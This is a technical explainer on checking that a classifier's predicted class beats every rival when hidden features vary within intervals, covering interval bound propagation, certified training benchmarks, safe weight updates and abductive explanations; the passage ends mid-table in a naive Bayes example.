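# Checking that the predicted class stays ahead of every rival when hidden features vary within bounds

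## How the test works when the final layer is linear

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. In many neural-network classifiers, the earlier layers turn the input into a vector of numbers, called hidden features or activations, and a final layer turns those features into one score per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

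The exact feature values are often unknown. Slight noise in an image can leave each feature anywhere within some range, or an explanation of a decision may fix a few facts about the input and leave the rest open. The test must then determine whether the predicted class keeps the highest score for every combination of feature values within the ranges. Trying many combinations cannot settle this. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from handwritten digit recognition. After a strong search for harmful changes to an image of an eight, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify the image as a two.

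When the final layer is linear, proving that the predicted class stays ahead takes only a little arithmetic. For each rival class, the dominance test finds the feature values within the bounds that are worst for the predicted class relative to that rival, and checks that the predicted class is still ahead.

### Features, logits and the box

Let h = (h_1, …, h_n) be the vector of hidden features. A linear head computes the class scores as

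z = Wh + b

where the matrix W has one row of weights per class and the vector b holds one constant per class, the bias. The score of class k, its logit, is therefore z_k = w_k1 h_1 + … + w_kn h_n + b_k. Many networks go on to convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the logits alone decide the prediction.

Each feature h_j has an interval from l_j to u_j. The box is the set of all vectors in which every feature lies in its own interval. With two features, the box is a rectangle. The arithmetic is the same whether the intervals come from a limit on how far the pixels of an image can change, from known similarities between an image and stored examples, or from another source.

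### The smallest margin over one rival

Let c be the predicted class and k a rival. The margin of c over k is z_c − z_k, so a positive margin means that c leads. Subtracting one logit from the other gives

z_c − z_k = Σ_j d_j h_j + (b_c − b_k), with d_j = w_cj − w_kj

The number d_j is the amount by which one extra unit of feature j helps c relative to k. Where d_j is positive, low values of the feature are bad for c, and the worst value is l_j. Where d_j is negative, high values are bad and the worst is u_j. Where d_j is zero the feature has no effect on this margin and either end will do. The smallest margin is then the sum of three parts:

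- d_j l_j, added up over the features with positive d_j;
- d_j u_j, added up over the features with negative d_j;
- the difference of the biases, b_c − b_k.

The feature values chosen in this way form a corner of the box, which is the worst-case vector for rival k. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use the same rule to build one vector per rival in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. The dominance test passes if the smallest margin is positive for every rival.

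An equivalent form uses the centre of each interval, m_j = (l_j + u_j)/2, and its radius, r_j = (u_j − l_j)/2:

smallest margin = Σ_j d_j m_j + (b_c − b_k) − Σ_j |d_j| r_j

The first two terms are the margin at the centre of the box. The last term is the most the margin can fall between the centre and a corner, because moving feature j to its worse end lowers the margin by |d_j| r_j, whichever end that is. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) has the same formula for a linear layer whose inputs all have radius ε. Its lower bound is Wx − ε|W|1 + b, where x is the centre, |W| contains the absolute values of the weights and 1 is a vector of ones.

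Gowal and colleagues and Soria and colleagues both reverse this subtraction, taking the rival's score minus the score of c, so their test passes when the largest value is at or below zero. Work on robustness also usually uses the true class of a labelled image in place of c.

### An example with three classes

This example has two features and three classes. The weights are (3, 1) for class A, (2, 2) for class B and (4, −2) for class C, and the biases are 0, 0 and −5. Feature h_1 lies in [2, 4] and h_2 in [0, 1]. At the centre of this box, (3, 0.5), the logits are 9.5 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so the classifier predicts A.

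Subtracting B's weights from A's gives d = (1, −1), so A's margin over B is smallest when h_1 is at its lowest and h_2 is at its highest, which is the corner (2, 1). There A scores 7 and B scores 6, a margin of 1. The centre-and-radius form gives the same answer, because the margin at the centre is 2.5 and it can fall by at most 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which leaves 1.

For C, the weight differences are d = (−1, 3) and the bias difference is 5. The margin is smallest when h_1 is high and h_2 is low, at the corner (4, 0), where A scores 12 and C scores 11, so the margin is again 1. Both margins are positive, so the test passes and A wins everywhere in the box.

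Now suppose h_1 can lie anywhere in [2, 6]. The comparison with B does not change, since its worst case is at the lower end of h_1's range. The worst case against C moves to (6, 0), where A scores 18 and C scores 19. The test fails, as it should, because the classifier predicts C at that point.

### Why the answer is exact

Each term d_j h_j depends on only one feature, and within the box each feature can take any value in its interval regardless of the others. No vector in the box can therefore have a margin smaller than the sum of the smallest terms, and the worst-case vector is in the box and has exactly that margin. So the formula gives the true minimum, while many verification methods for neural networks give only a lower bound. The test is both sound (it never passes when some vector in the box would change the prediction) and complete (it always passes when c beats every rival throughout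 the box).

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. A continuous classifier predicts the same class, without ties, throughout a region of inputs if and only if the tightest possible bounds on all the logit differences have the right sign. These bounds are intractable to compute for a deep network with ReLU activations (units that replace negative values by zero), but the formula above gives them for a linear head over a box.

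Checking the rivals one at a time gives the same answer as checking them together, even though the worst-case vector differs from rival to rival. In the example, it is (2, 1) against B and (4, 0) against C. Separate checks are enough because the prediction changes if even one rival moves ahead. *DeepFool* (2015), which studies the smallest change to an input that fools a classifier, describes this geometrically. The region where a linear classifier outputs one label is a convex polyhedron, a body with flat faces, and each face belongs to a rival. A box lies inside the polyhedron exactly when it lies on the right side of every face, and one can check the faces separately.

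The test takes about as much work as computing the logits. For each rival, it makes one pass over two rows of weights, with a subtraction, a sign check and a multiplication for each feature. With K classes and n features, this comes to (K − 1) × n such steps. Checking every corner of the box would be infeasible, because a box with 512 features has 2^512 corners, a number with 155 digits. The centre-and-radius form is often more convenient on the hardware that runs neural networks. Gowal and colleagues point out that it gives both the lower and upper bounds of a linear layer with two matrix multiplications, whereas working directly with the interval endpoints takes four.

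Shrinking the intervals never lowers the smallest margin, so a program that narrows a box step by step never has to recheck a rival that has already passed. Soria and colleagues use this in their algorithms, which keep a list of unverified rivals and remove each one once its margin is large enough.

A failed test also gives a concrete feature vector that anyone can check by putting it into the head. In the example, C scores higher than A at (6, 0). If the smallest margin over k is negative, c is not the winner at the worst-case vector for k, but k may not be the winner either, because a third class may score higher still. When the margin is positive, its size shows how much further the bounds can widen. In the original box, A leads C by 1, and each unit added to the upper end of h_1 lowers that lead by |d_1| = 1, so the upper end can rise from 4 to 5 before the lead reaches zero.

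The same arithmetic works for any requirement that is linear in the logits. For example, to check that A leads every rival by at least 0.5, we compare the smallest margins with 0.5 instead of zero. Gowal and colleagues state their verification problem in this general form and treat the robustness of a class as one case.

### Ties

With h_1 in [2, 5], the worst-case vector against C is (5, 0), where A and C both score 15. Whether the test should pass depends on how the classifier handles ties.

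Papers differ on how to treat ties. Mao and colleagues require a strict inequality, so the class being checked must be the unique winner. *DeepFool* likewise counts a classifier as fooled once a rival ties with the predicted class. Soria and colleagues define domination with "greater than or equal to", but the pseudocode of their first algorithm uses "greater than". Their proof that a verified explanation is sufficient shows that the logit of c is at least as high as every rival's and concludes that the classifier predicts c, which follows only if ties go to c.

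The strict version is the safe choice because it does not rely on a tie-breaking rule. If the rule is known, the requirement can be slightly weaker. For example, if the program returns the first class in its list among those with the highest score, c needs a margin above zero over the classes listed before it, but a margin of zero is enough over those listed after it. Under that rule, A would still be the prediction at (5, 0). In practice, rounding errors matter more than exact ties. A computed margin of 0.0000001 may really be zero or negative, so a careful implementation requires a margin larger than the error its arithmetic can introduce.

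### Bounding each logit on its own

A simpler check, the separate-logit test, computes the lowest logit that c can have in the box and the highest logit that each rival can have, and passes if the first exceeds all the others. The test is sound, because if the lowest possible logit of c is above the highest possible logit of k, then c leads k at every vector in the box. It is not complete, because it can fail even when c leads every rival throughout the box.

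In the first box of the example, the separate-logit test fails although A leads both rivals by at least 1 throughout. The lowest logit of A is 6, at (2, 0). The highest logit of B is 10, at (4, 1), and the highest of C is 11, at (4, 0), which gives margins of −4 and −5. These margins compare A's logit at h_1 = 2 with the rivals' logits at h_1 = 4, but all three classes receive the same feature vector.

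The check comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer, from intervals on the input. At the final layer, IBP gives one interval per logit. Gowal and colleagues combine these intervals into a set of worst-case logits by taking the lower end for the true class and the upper end for every other class. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), a paper on changing trained models with guarantees, does the same, on the grounds that accuracy never falls as the correct class's logit rises and never rises as another class's logit does. This argument is valid, but there may be no single feature vector that produces all of the worst-case logits together.

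The centre-and-radius form gives the exact amount lost. Going from the centre to the lowest logit of c costs |w_cj| r_j for each feature, and going from the centre to the highest logit of k adds |w_kj| r_j. The separate-logit test thus subtracts (|w_cj| + |w_kj|) r_j from the central margin, where the dominance test subtracts |w_cj − w_kj| r_j. If the two weights have opposite signs, or if one of them is zero, the two amounts are equal. If the weights share a sign, the first amount is larger by twice the smaller absolute weight, times r_j. Since r_j is half the width of the interval, this gives

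gap = Σ_j (u_j − l_j) × min(|w_cj|, |w_kj|), over the features whose two weights share a sign

For A and B, the first feature contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the gap and the second contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The total is 5, the distance from 1 to −4. For A and C, only the first feature contributes, because the second feature's weights, 1 and −2, have opposite signs. The gap is 2 × 3 = 6, the distance from 1 to −5.

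Mao and colleagues find the same loss of precision in networks made only of several linear layers. Multiplying the weight matrices before taking absolute values gives the tightest bounds, because terms of opposite sign can cancel. Layer-by-layer propagation takes the absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. The separate-logit test is the two-layer case, where the second layer only subtracts one logit from another. In this case, their condition for the two kinds of bound to agree on every box is that the weights of c and k are never both positive or both negative on the same feature.

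Adding the same vector v to every row of W changes every logit by the same amount, v_1 h_1 + … + v_n h_n, so the order of the classes and the softmax probabilities stay the same at every h. The differences d_j also stay the same, so the dominance test does not change. The margins in the separate-logit test do change, because they depend on the absolute size of the weights. The table shows the smallest margins of A over B and C on the first box under each test.

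| Weights of A, B and C | Dominance test (B, C) | Separate-logit test (B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 1), (2, 2), (4, −2) | 1, 1 | −4, −5 |
| After adding (10, 10) to each row | 1, 1 | −34, −33 |
| After subtracting (3, 1) from each row | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

These are three ways of writing the same classifier. Large weights shared by all classes can make the separate-logit test fail by an arbitrarily large margin. Subtracting the predicted class's row from every row, as in the last line, makes the test exact, because A's logit is then constant and only the rivals' logits vary.

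The usual remedy, which is equivalent, is to merge the final layer with the subtraction of logits into a single linear layer before computing any bounds. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) and *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* both do this. Gowal and colleagues call the step elision of the last layer and prove that the bound it gives is at least as tight. They also measured its effect on training, using MNIST handwritten digits in which each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could change by up to 0.4. They trained networks to minimise a worst-case loss with and without the merged layer, ten times for each setting, and compared the proven upper bounds on the error rate under such changes. For their smallest network and one choice of loss function, merging lowered the median bound from 30.09% to 26.21%. With the cross-entropy loss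 that they preferred, the median fell from 25.67% to 24.94% for the smallest network and only from 16.39% to 16.33% for the largest. They computed all these final bounds with the merged layer, so the figures measure its effect on training, not how often the separate-logit test would have failed on a finished network.

Decision theory has the same pair of tests. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares rules for choosing between options when a probability is known only to lie in an interval. Under maximality, one option beats another if the lowest expected value of the difference between them is positive. Under interval dominance, the lowest expected value of one must exceed the highest expected value of the other. His example is a coin that lands heads with a probability p between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on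 tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected values are 4p and 4.4p − 0.3. The first bet is ahead by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is never less than 0.02, so maximality rules out the second bet. The expected values range from 1.12 to 2.80 for the first bet and from 0.932 to 2.78 for the second, so neither bet beats the other under interval dominance. Here p corresponds to a single feature with weights 4 and 4.4. The gap formula gives 0.42 × 4 = 1.68, which is the difference between the lowest margin under maximality, 0.02, and the margin under interval dominance, 1.12 − 2.78 = −1.66.

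### What the test assumes

The derivation needs only the margin to be linear in the features, not the individual logits, so Soria and colleagues state their assumption about the difference between two logits. A linear head would still qualify if the same nonlinear function of h were added to every logit, because that function cancels in the difference, just as a common vector added to every row of W does. If the margin is nonlinear, as it generally is when the head has a further layer with activation functions, the smallest margin may no longer be at the corner given by the signs.

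The intervals must also contain every value that the guarantee is meant to cover, or the test is unsound. For example, if h_1 can reach 6 but the test uses [2, 4], the test passes even though C wins at (6, 0). Intervals that are too wide keep the test sound, but they may make it fail where narrower ones would have let it pass. How far to trust a passed test therefore depends mostly on where its intervals came from.

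Finally, the box treats the features as independent. In a real network they seldom are, because they all come from the same input, and a high value of one may go together with a high value of another. The box then contains vectors that the network cannot produce. A passed test is still valid, because c wins everywhere in the box, including at every vector the network can produce. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the failure may occur only at vectors the network cannot produce. For example, the test on the wider box, with h_1 in [2, 6], fails at (6, 0) as before. But if the earlier layers always produce h_2 = (h_1 − 2)/4, then h_2 is 1 whenever h_1 is 6, and there A beats C by 19 to 17. A leads both rivals by at least 2 over all the vectors that this network can produce.

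Mao and colleagues show how this kind of error builds up in a small network. For inputs with both coordinates between −1 and 1, the correct class leads its only rival by at least 0.3. After the first layer and its ReLU units, even the smallest box around the reachable features contains points that no input produces. Propagating intervals through the remaining layer adds more error and gives a lower bound of −0.6 on the lead.

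## Image classifiers whose pixel perturbations become feature intervals

For image classifiers, the feature intervals usually come from a limit on how much the pixels can change. Gowal and colleagues consider an attacker who may change every pixel independently by up to a fixed amount ε. They want to prove that the network correctly classifies every image the attacker could make. For colour photographs with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between the lowest and highest values.

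Each pixel can vary from its value minus ε to its value plus ε, so the allowed images form a box. IBP turns this box into a box of hidden features, and the dominance test runs on that second box.

### From pixels to a box of features

IBP needs one rule for each kind of layer. For an affine layer, such as a fully connected layer or a convolution, it uses the centre-and-radius form, which gives output centres Wm + b and radii |W|r. ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying ReLU to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval. The same rule works for other increasing functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid.

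As an example, take an image with two pixels, x_1 and x_2, both equal to 0.5, and let ε be 0.1. Each pixel then lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The first layer has two neurons:

a_1 = 6x_1 + 4x_2 − 2

a_2 = 5x_1 − 5x_2

The bounds follow in three steps:

- The centres are the values at the original image, 3 for a_1 and 0 for a_2.
- The radii are 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1 and 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, so a_1 lies in [2, 4] and a_2 in [−1, 1].
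- The ReLU leaves the first interval as it is and cuts the second to [0, 1].

The resulting intervals, h_1 in [2, 4] and h_2 in [0, 1], form the first box of the three-class example above. The unchanged image has features h = (3, 0), and the same linear head gives logits of 9 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C. The dominance test shows that A leads both rivals by at least 1 everywhere in this box, so no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter the prediction.

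In a deeper network, these steps repeat until the box reaches the last hidden layer. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

The propagation stops there because Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the class comparison, as described earlier. The merged weights are the differences d_j, so the last step is the dominance test.

### Why the certificate can fail when the prediction is safe

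A box can include feature vectors that the network never produces, as the one in this example does. The network produces the worst-case vector against C, (4, 0), when both pixels are 0.6, so A's lead over C can fall to 1. The worst-case vector against B, (2, 1), never occurs, because feature h_1 equals 2 only when both pixels are 0.4, and then h_2 is 0. A's actual smallest lead over B is 2.

The difference matters once ε grows to 0.16. The box becomes [1.4, 4.6] for h_1 and [0, 1.6] for h_2. The lowest margin over B in this box is −0.2, so the test fails, even though A leads B by at least 1.4 and C by at least 0.4 on every allowed image. A better final test on the same box could not help, because IBP discarded the dependence between the two features when it built the box.

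Mao and colleagues measure how close IBP comes to the tightest possible bounds, which would decide robustness exactly. They define tightness as the radius of the tightest interval divided by the radius of the interval that IBP computes layer by layer. A tightness of 1 means that IBP's bounds are the tightest possible, and a value near 0 means that they are almost useless.

For networks made only of linear layers, tightness can be computed from the weights. Without the ReLU, A's margin over B in the example is a_1 − a_2 = x_1 + 9x_2 − 2. Raising the first pixel raises both neurons, so its effects on the margin nearly cancel, leaving x_1 with a coefficient of 6 − 5 = 1. The true radius at ε = 0.1 is 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1. IBP adds the radii of the two neurons and gets 2, so the tightness is one half.

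In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input and output, the products of the weights along the paths between them never have opposite signs, so the paths' contributions cannot cancel. Networks with no negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some with negative weights.

Few networks meet the condition, because it ties the signs of the weights together. If no weight is zero, the sign of each path is the product of two weight signs. In any two-by-two block of the combined weight matrix, three signs determine the fourth. For a combined matrix with 10 rows and 10 columns, this leaves only 19 of the 100 signs free. Mao and colleagues conclude that exact intervals severely limit what a network can compute, which helps explain why training for tight intervals lowers accuracy.

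Freshly initialised networks are far from this condition. In Mao and colleagues' analysis of linear networks, tightness at initialisation falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. IBP is therefore unlikely to prove much about a deep network unless the network was trained for it.

### Training the network to suit the bounds

Gowal and colleagues put the bounds into the training loss:

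L = κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss)

Both parts use cross-entropy, which for a single image equals ln(1 + Σ_k exp(−margin over k)), where k runs over all rivals. The ordinary loss uses the margins at the original image, and the worst-case loss uses the lowest margins that the bounds allow. In the example with ε = 0.1, the original margins of 3 and 2 give an ordinary loss of 0.17, and the lowest margins of 1 and 1 give a worst-case loss of 0.55. With κ = 1/2, the total is 0.36.

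The worst-case loss falls when the margins at the centre of the box grow, when the radii shrink, or when the head relies less on features with wide intervals. All of these depend on the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve the bounds as well as the predictions. A network can therefore learn weights for which a crude bounding method is good enough.

Gowal and colleagues start training with ε = 0 and slowly raise it to the target value or somewhat beyond. Without this gradual increase, the intervals in large networks can grow out of control from layer to layer. When they left it out on MNIST digits with a target of 0.4, no network learned the task, and the best accuracy was 11.35%. They also start with κ = 1, so that the network first learns the ordinary task, and then lower κ to 1/2 or 0.

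They also tracked how the bounds changed during training in a small network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units. For one training point, they sampled the allowed inputs densely and compared the resulting outputs with the IBP box. The box was far too large at first but tightened with training.

Mao and colleagues later measured the same effect in ReLU networks. IBP training made the intervals almost exact, while methods that do not use IBP barely raised their tightness. Wider networks achieved better certified accuracy, but deeper ones did not. Some methods that raise tightness less than pure IBP training perform better overall, so a network can be provably robust without nearly exact intervals.

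### What the 2018 experiments achieved

Gowal and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, the largest with 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters. They tested them on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and on photographs of house numbers. For the final figures, they ran an exact solver on each test image for up to ten minutes and then tried an approximate one. If neither was conclusive, they counted the image as an error, so the resulting percentage is an upper bound on the error rate under the worst allowed changes.

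The table compares these bounds with those from IBP alone and with earlier published results that Gowal and colleagues cite for the same ε. The ordinary errors are measured on unchanged images.

| Images and ε | Ordinary error, standard training | Ordinary error, IBP training | Proven bound, IBP alone | Proven bound, with solvers | Earlier published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.65% | 1.06% | 2.92% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
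| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% | 8.21% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66% | 29.84% | 55.88% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% | 68.44% | 67.96% | 78.22% |

IBP alone came within half a percentage point of the solvers in two of the four rows. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP failed to verify almost 6% of the test images that the solvers could. The final layer may explain part of this gap, since Gowal and colleagues say the IBP figures come from worst-case logits, which bound each class separately.

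An earlier method had a better bound than IBP only in that same row. That method, by Wong and colleagues, uses a tighter relaxation than IBP, which means it approximates the values the network can reach more closely. IBP's advantage on MNIST at 0.1 is also smaller than in the published figures, because Gowal and colleagues brought Wong's method down to 3.01% when they trained it themselves.

IBP was also much faster than Wong's method. For the smallest network on MNIST, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, two minutes with Wong's method and 1.5 seconds with standard training. This speed let Gowal and colleagues train a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255. The proven bound on its error was 93.87%, which is better than the 99.9% error of random guessing but of little practical use. Its error on unchanged images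 was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for a network with standard training.

On CIFAR-10, IBP training at 8/255 tripled the error on unchanged photographs. The first-layer filters of the IBP networks were unusually sparse. Gowal and colleagues took this as a sign that the training strongly limits a network's capacity, so they recommended larger networks.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The leading methods for ordinary ReLU networks still use IBP but combine it with adversarial training, which trains a network on harmful changes found by a search. SABR searches for a harmful image, then propagates only a small box around it. TAPS uses intervals in the first part of the network and a search in the rest. MTL-IBP adds the loss from a harmful image to the IBP loss, which is weighted by α.

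Most of these training losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. Researchers therefore run a separate verifier after training, one that is slower and more precise than IBP. They then report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which has the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in a June 2026 comparison. AD-CERT uses a teacher network that has already been adversarially trained. A student network receives an adversarially perturbed version of each training image and learns to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the unchanged image. A separately weighted IBP loss makes the student easier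 to verify.

Training the student on the teacher's probabilities gives each margin a finite target, the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probabilities for the two classes. If the teacher gives one class 0.6 and another 0.1, the target margin is ln 6, or about 1.8. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's margin grows, so training always pushes it higher. Melis and colleagues suggest that the teacher's smoother targets combine better with IBP.

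The comparison uses the same seven-layer convolutional design for AD-CERT and its teachers. It also includes CC-DIST, an earlier method that teaches the student to copy the teacher's hidden features. Each cell of the table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The middle column shows the earlier ReLU method with the highest certified accuracy. STAPS is a variant of TAPS that propagates a smaller box, and the comparison reports the better of the two. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

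| Images and ε | IBP | Best earlier ReLU method | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.16 / 98.52 (TAPS or STAPS) | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.56 / 93.95 (TAPS or STAPS) | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 81.55 / 64.60 (CC-DIST) | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 55.13 / 35.52 (CC-DIST) | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 43.78 / 27.88 (CC-DIST) | 40.06 / 28.19 |

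SortNet, a different kind of network whose design prevents its outputs from changing faster than its inputs, does better than AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% ordinary accuracy. It does much worse than AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet.

Since 2018, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved much more at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255. The error bounds of Gowal and colleagues correspond to certified accuracies of 50.02% at 2/255 and 32.04% at 8/255. AD-CERT is 15 percentage points higher at 2/255 but less than 4 points higher at 8/255. Plain IBP now reaches 35.28% at 8/255, so better training of the old method accounts for more of the gain there than the newer losses do. The comparison is rough because network designs and verifiers have also changed.

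The leads among the newest methods are small enough that tuning and chance could explain them. When Melis and colleagues retrained AD-CERT with the same settings for a second experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 35.60% instead of 35.84%. AD-CERT's lead over CC-DIST's published result is only 0.32 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a run with one setting tuned less carefully reached 27.68%, slightly below CC-DIST's published 27.88%. In the second experiment, all methods used the same teachers and training code, and AD-CERT beat CC-DIST by 5.40 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But CC-DIST scored almost 5 points below its own published result there, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

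Melis and colleagues also tested their networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the network still classified 36.69% of the test images correctly under attack, and the verifier proved 35.84% robust. The true figure lies between the two, so a perfect verifier would add at most 0.85 points. At 2/255, it would add at most 3.31 points. Larger improvements will have to come from more robust networks.

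Certified training still lowers ordinary accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, the AD-CERT student is 9.46 points less accurate than its teacher at 2/255 and 19.86 points less accurate at 8/255. The loss is under 1 point on MNIST and 6.72 points on Tiny ImageNet. The teachers' own adversarial training had already lowered their accuracy on unchanged photographs, to 88.67% for the 2/255 teacher and 73.55% for the 8/255 teacher. But the student's robustness is easier to prove than the teachers'. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried on each teacher within 1,000 seconds.

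A single pair of accuracies is also a poor way to rank these methods, because each has settings that trade one accuracy for the other. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compare ranges of trade-offs in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. For each method and benchmark, they tried 300 combinations of settings and kept those that no other combination beat on both accuracies. They tested IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and some close relatives, but not AD-CERT or CC-DIST.

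Many published results came from poorly tuned networks. Better tuning on Tiny ImageNet raised both the ordinary and certified accuracy of MTL-IBP by about 2 points. SABR was generally best when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave the strongest guarantees at the smaller values of ε. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all the methods performed similarly, and plain IBP was among the best for users who preferred higher ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled.

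They also found that published accuracies are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose the settings, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. Those separate images were taken from the training set, so having less training data may explain part of the drop. The problem also affects the table above, because many of its figures for earlier methods come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that tuned on test images.

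### When the weights vary instead of the pixels

Intervals can also describe changes to the network's weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* starts from a trained model and searches for a large box of weights, with one interval per weight, within which the model keeps a required accuracy on its original task. Anyone can then retrain the model on any new data with any method and keep this guarantee, as long as they move each weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end.

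Here the input image stays the same and the weights vary, so the first layer multiplies fixed pixels by uncertain weights. From the second layer on, the inputs are uncertain too, and the lowest and highest values of each product are among the four products of the interval endpoints. *Provably Safe Model Updates* reports that the bounds take at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses the same kind of intervals to bound the weights that training could produce, and applies this to data poisoning, the removal of training data and privacy.

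*Provably Safe Model Updates* bounds each logit separately, which can make the bound on the lead very loose when the features vary. If only the final layer's weights vary, the bound is exact for a single image. Each class has its own row of weights, so the weights that lower A's logit and the weights that raise C's logit can occur together. For the earlier image with h = (3, 0), if every weight in the head can vary by up to 0.2, each logit can move by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The separate bounds therefore guarantee that A's lead over C, which starts at 2, stays at or above 0.8, and some choice of weights brings it to exactly 0.8.

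Several of the paper's experiments have this form. In one, the researchers trained a linear layer to detect hate speech using text features from existing language models, then computed safe intervals for that layer alone. When earlier layers vary too, the features become uncertain and the separate bounds loosen again, so merging the class comparison into the last layer would help.

Bounding accuracy over a set of images adds another source of looseness. The method finds the worst weights for each image separately and averages the results, even though a real update uses the same weights for all images. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be lower than the accuracy of every model in the box.

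The guarantee also depends on a sample of images. To extend it to new images from the same source, *Provably Safe Model Updates* subtracts a safety margin that shrinks as the sample grows. The margin is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images at 95% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. The result no longer applies if the source changes.

In deep networks, small intervals in the early layers can become wide ones at the output, so the search may let the early weights vary very little. The choice of which weights may vary matters even in a small convolutional network. The researchers trained one to recognise MNIST digits in stages, adding new digits each time. With plain intervals around the first-stage weights, accuracy on the second stage averaged only 20%. When they used a small sample of second-stage images to choose which weights could vary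 and froze the other 82.5%, the average rose to 73%.

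## Finding the fewest facts that settle a two-class linear decision

Intervals can also describe missing information. Suppose a model has classified a person from twenty answers on a form. One way to explain the decision is to find a few answers that guarantee it whatever the other answers are.

A set of facts that settles the decision is called an abductive explanation. If the features in the set keep their observed values, the predicted class stays the same whatever values the other features take within their ranges. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, describes these explanations as answers to the question "Why?". Other papers call them sufficient reasons or PI-explanations.

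Most definitions also rule out redundant facts, so that removing any one fact breaks the guarantee. An explanation without redundant facts may still be longer than necessary. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three binary features. The values of the first two features guarantee the class only together, but the value of the third is enough by itself.

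### Checking a set of facts

The linear models in this section use the inputs themselves as features. The dominance test can check a set of facts when each fixed feature has a zero-width interval at its observed value and each free feature has its whole range. The test is exact, so it passes if and only if the facts guarantee the class.

In the earlier three-class example, h_1 lies in [2, 6] and h_2 in [0, 1]. Suppose the observed values are (3, 0.5). With both features free, the test fails at (6, 0). With only h_1 fixed at 3, A leads both rivals by at least 2. With only h_2 fixed at 0.5, A leads B by at least 1.5 and C by at least 0.5. Either fact alone therefore explains the prediction.

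Checking is much harder for classifiers in general. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) cites a proof that it is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The usual definition also lets the free features vary independently, even when some combinations are impossible, which can make explanations longer than necessary. One of Cooper and Amgoud's classifiers outputs 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant. For a man, the output is 0, and the definition requires an explanation to state both that he is male and that he is not pregnant. If the definition excluded pregnant men, the first fact would be enough.

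### Guessing a listener's age from radio stations

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) uses a naive Bayes classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or older from whether they like each of four radio stations. The classifier treats the four answers as independent within each class. For each class, it multiplies the share of listeners in that class by the probability of each observed answer given that class, then predicts the class with the larger product.

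In the model, 10% of listeners are young and 90% are older. The listener in the example likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 or 4.

| Answer | Probability if young | Probability if older | Cost of freeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 6.43 |
| Does not like station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.90 |
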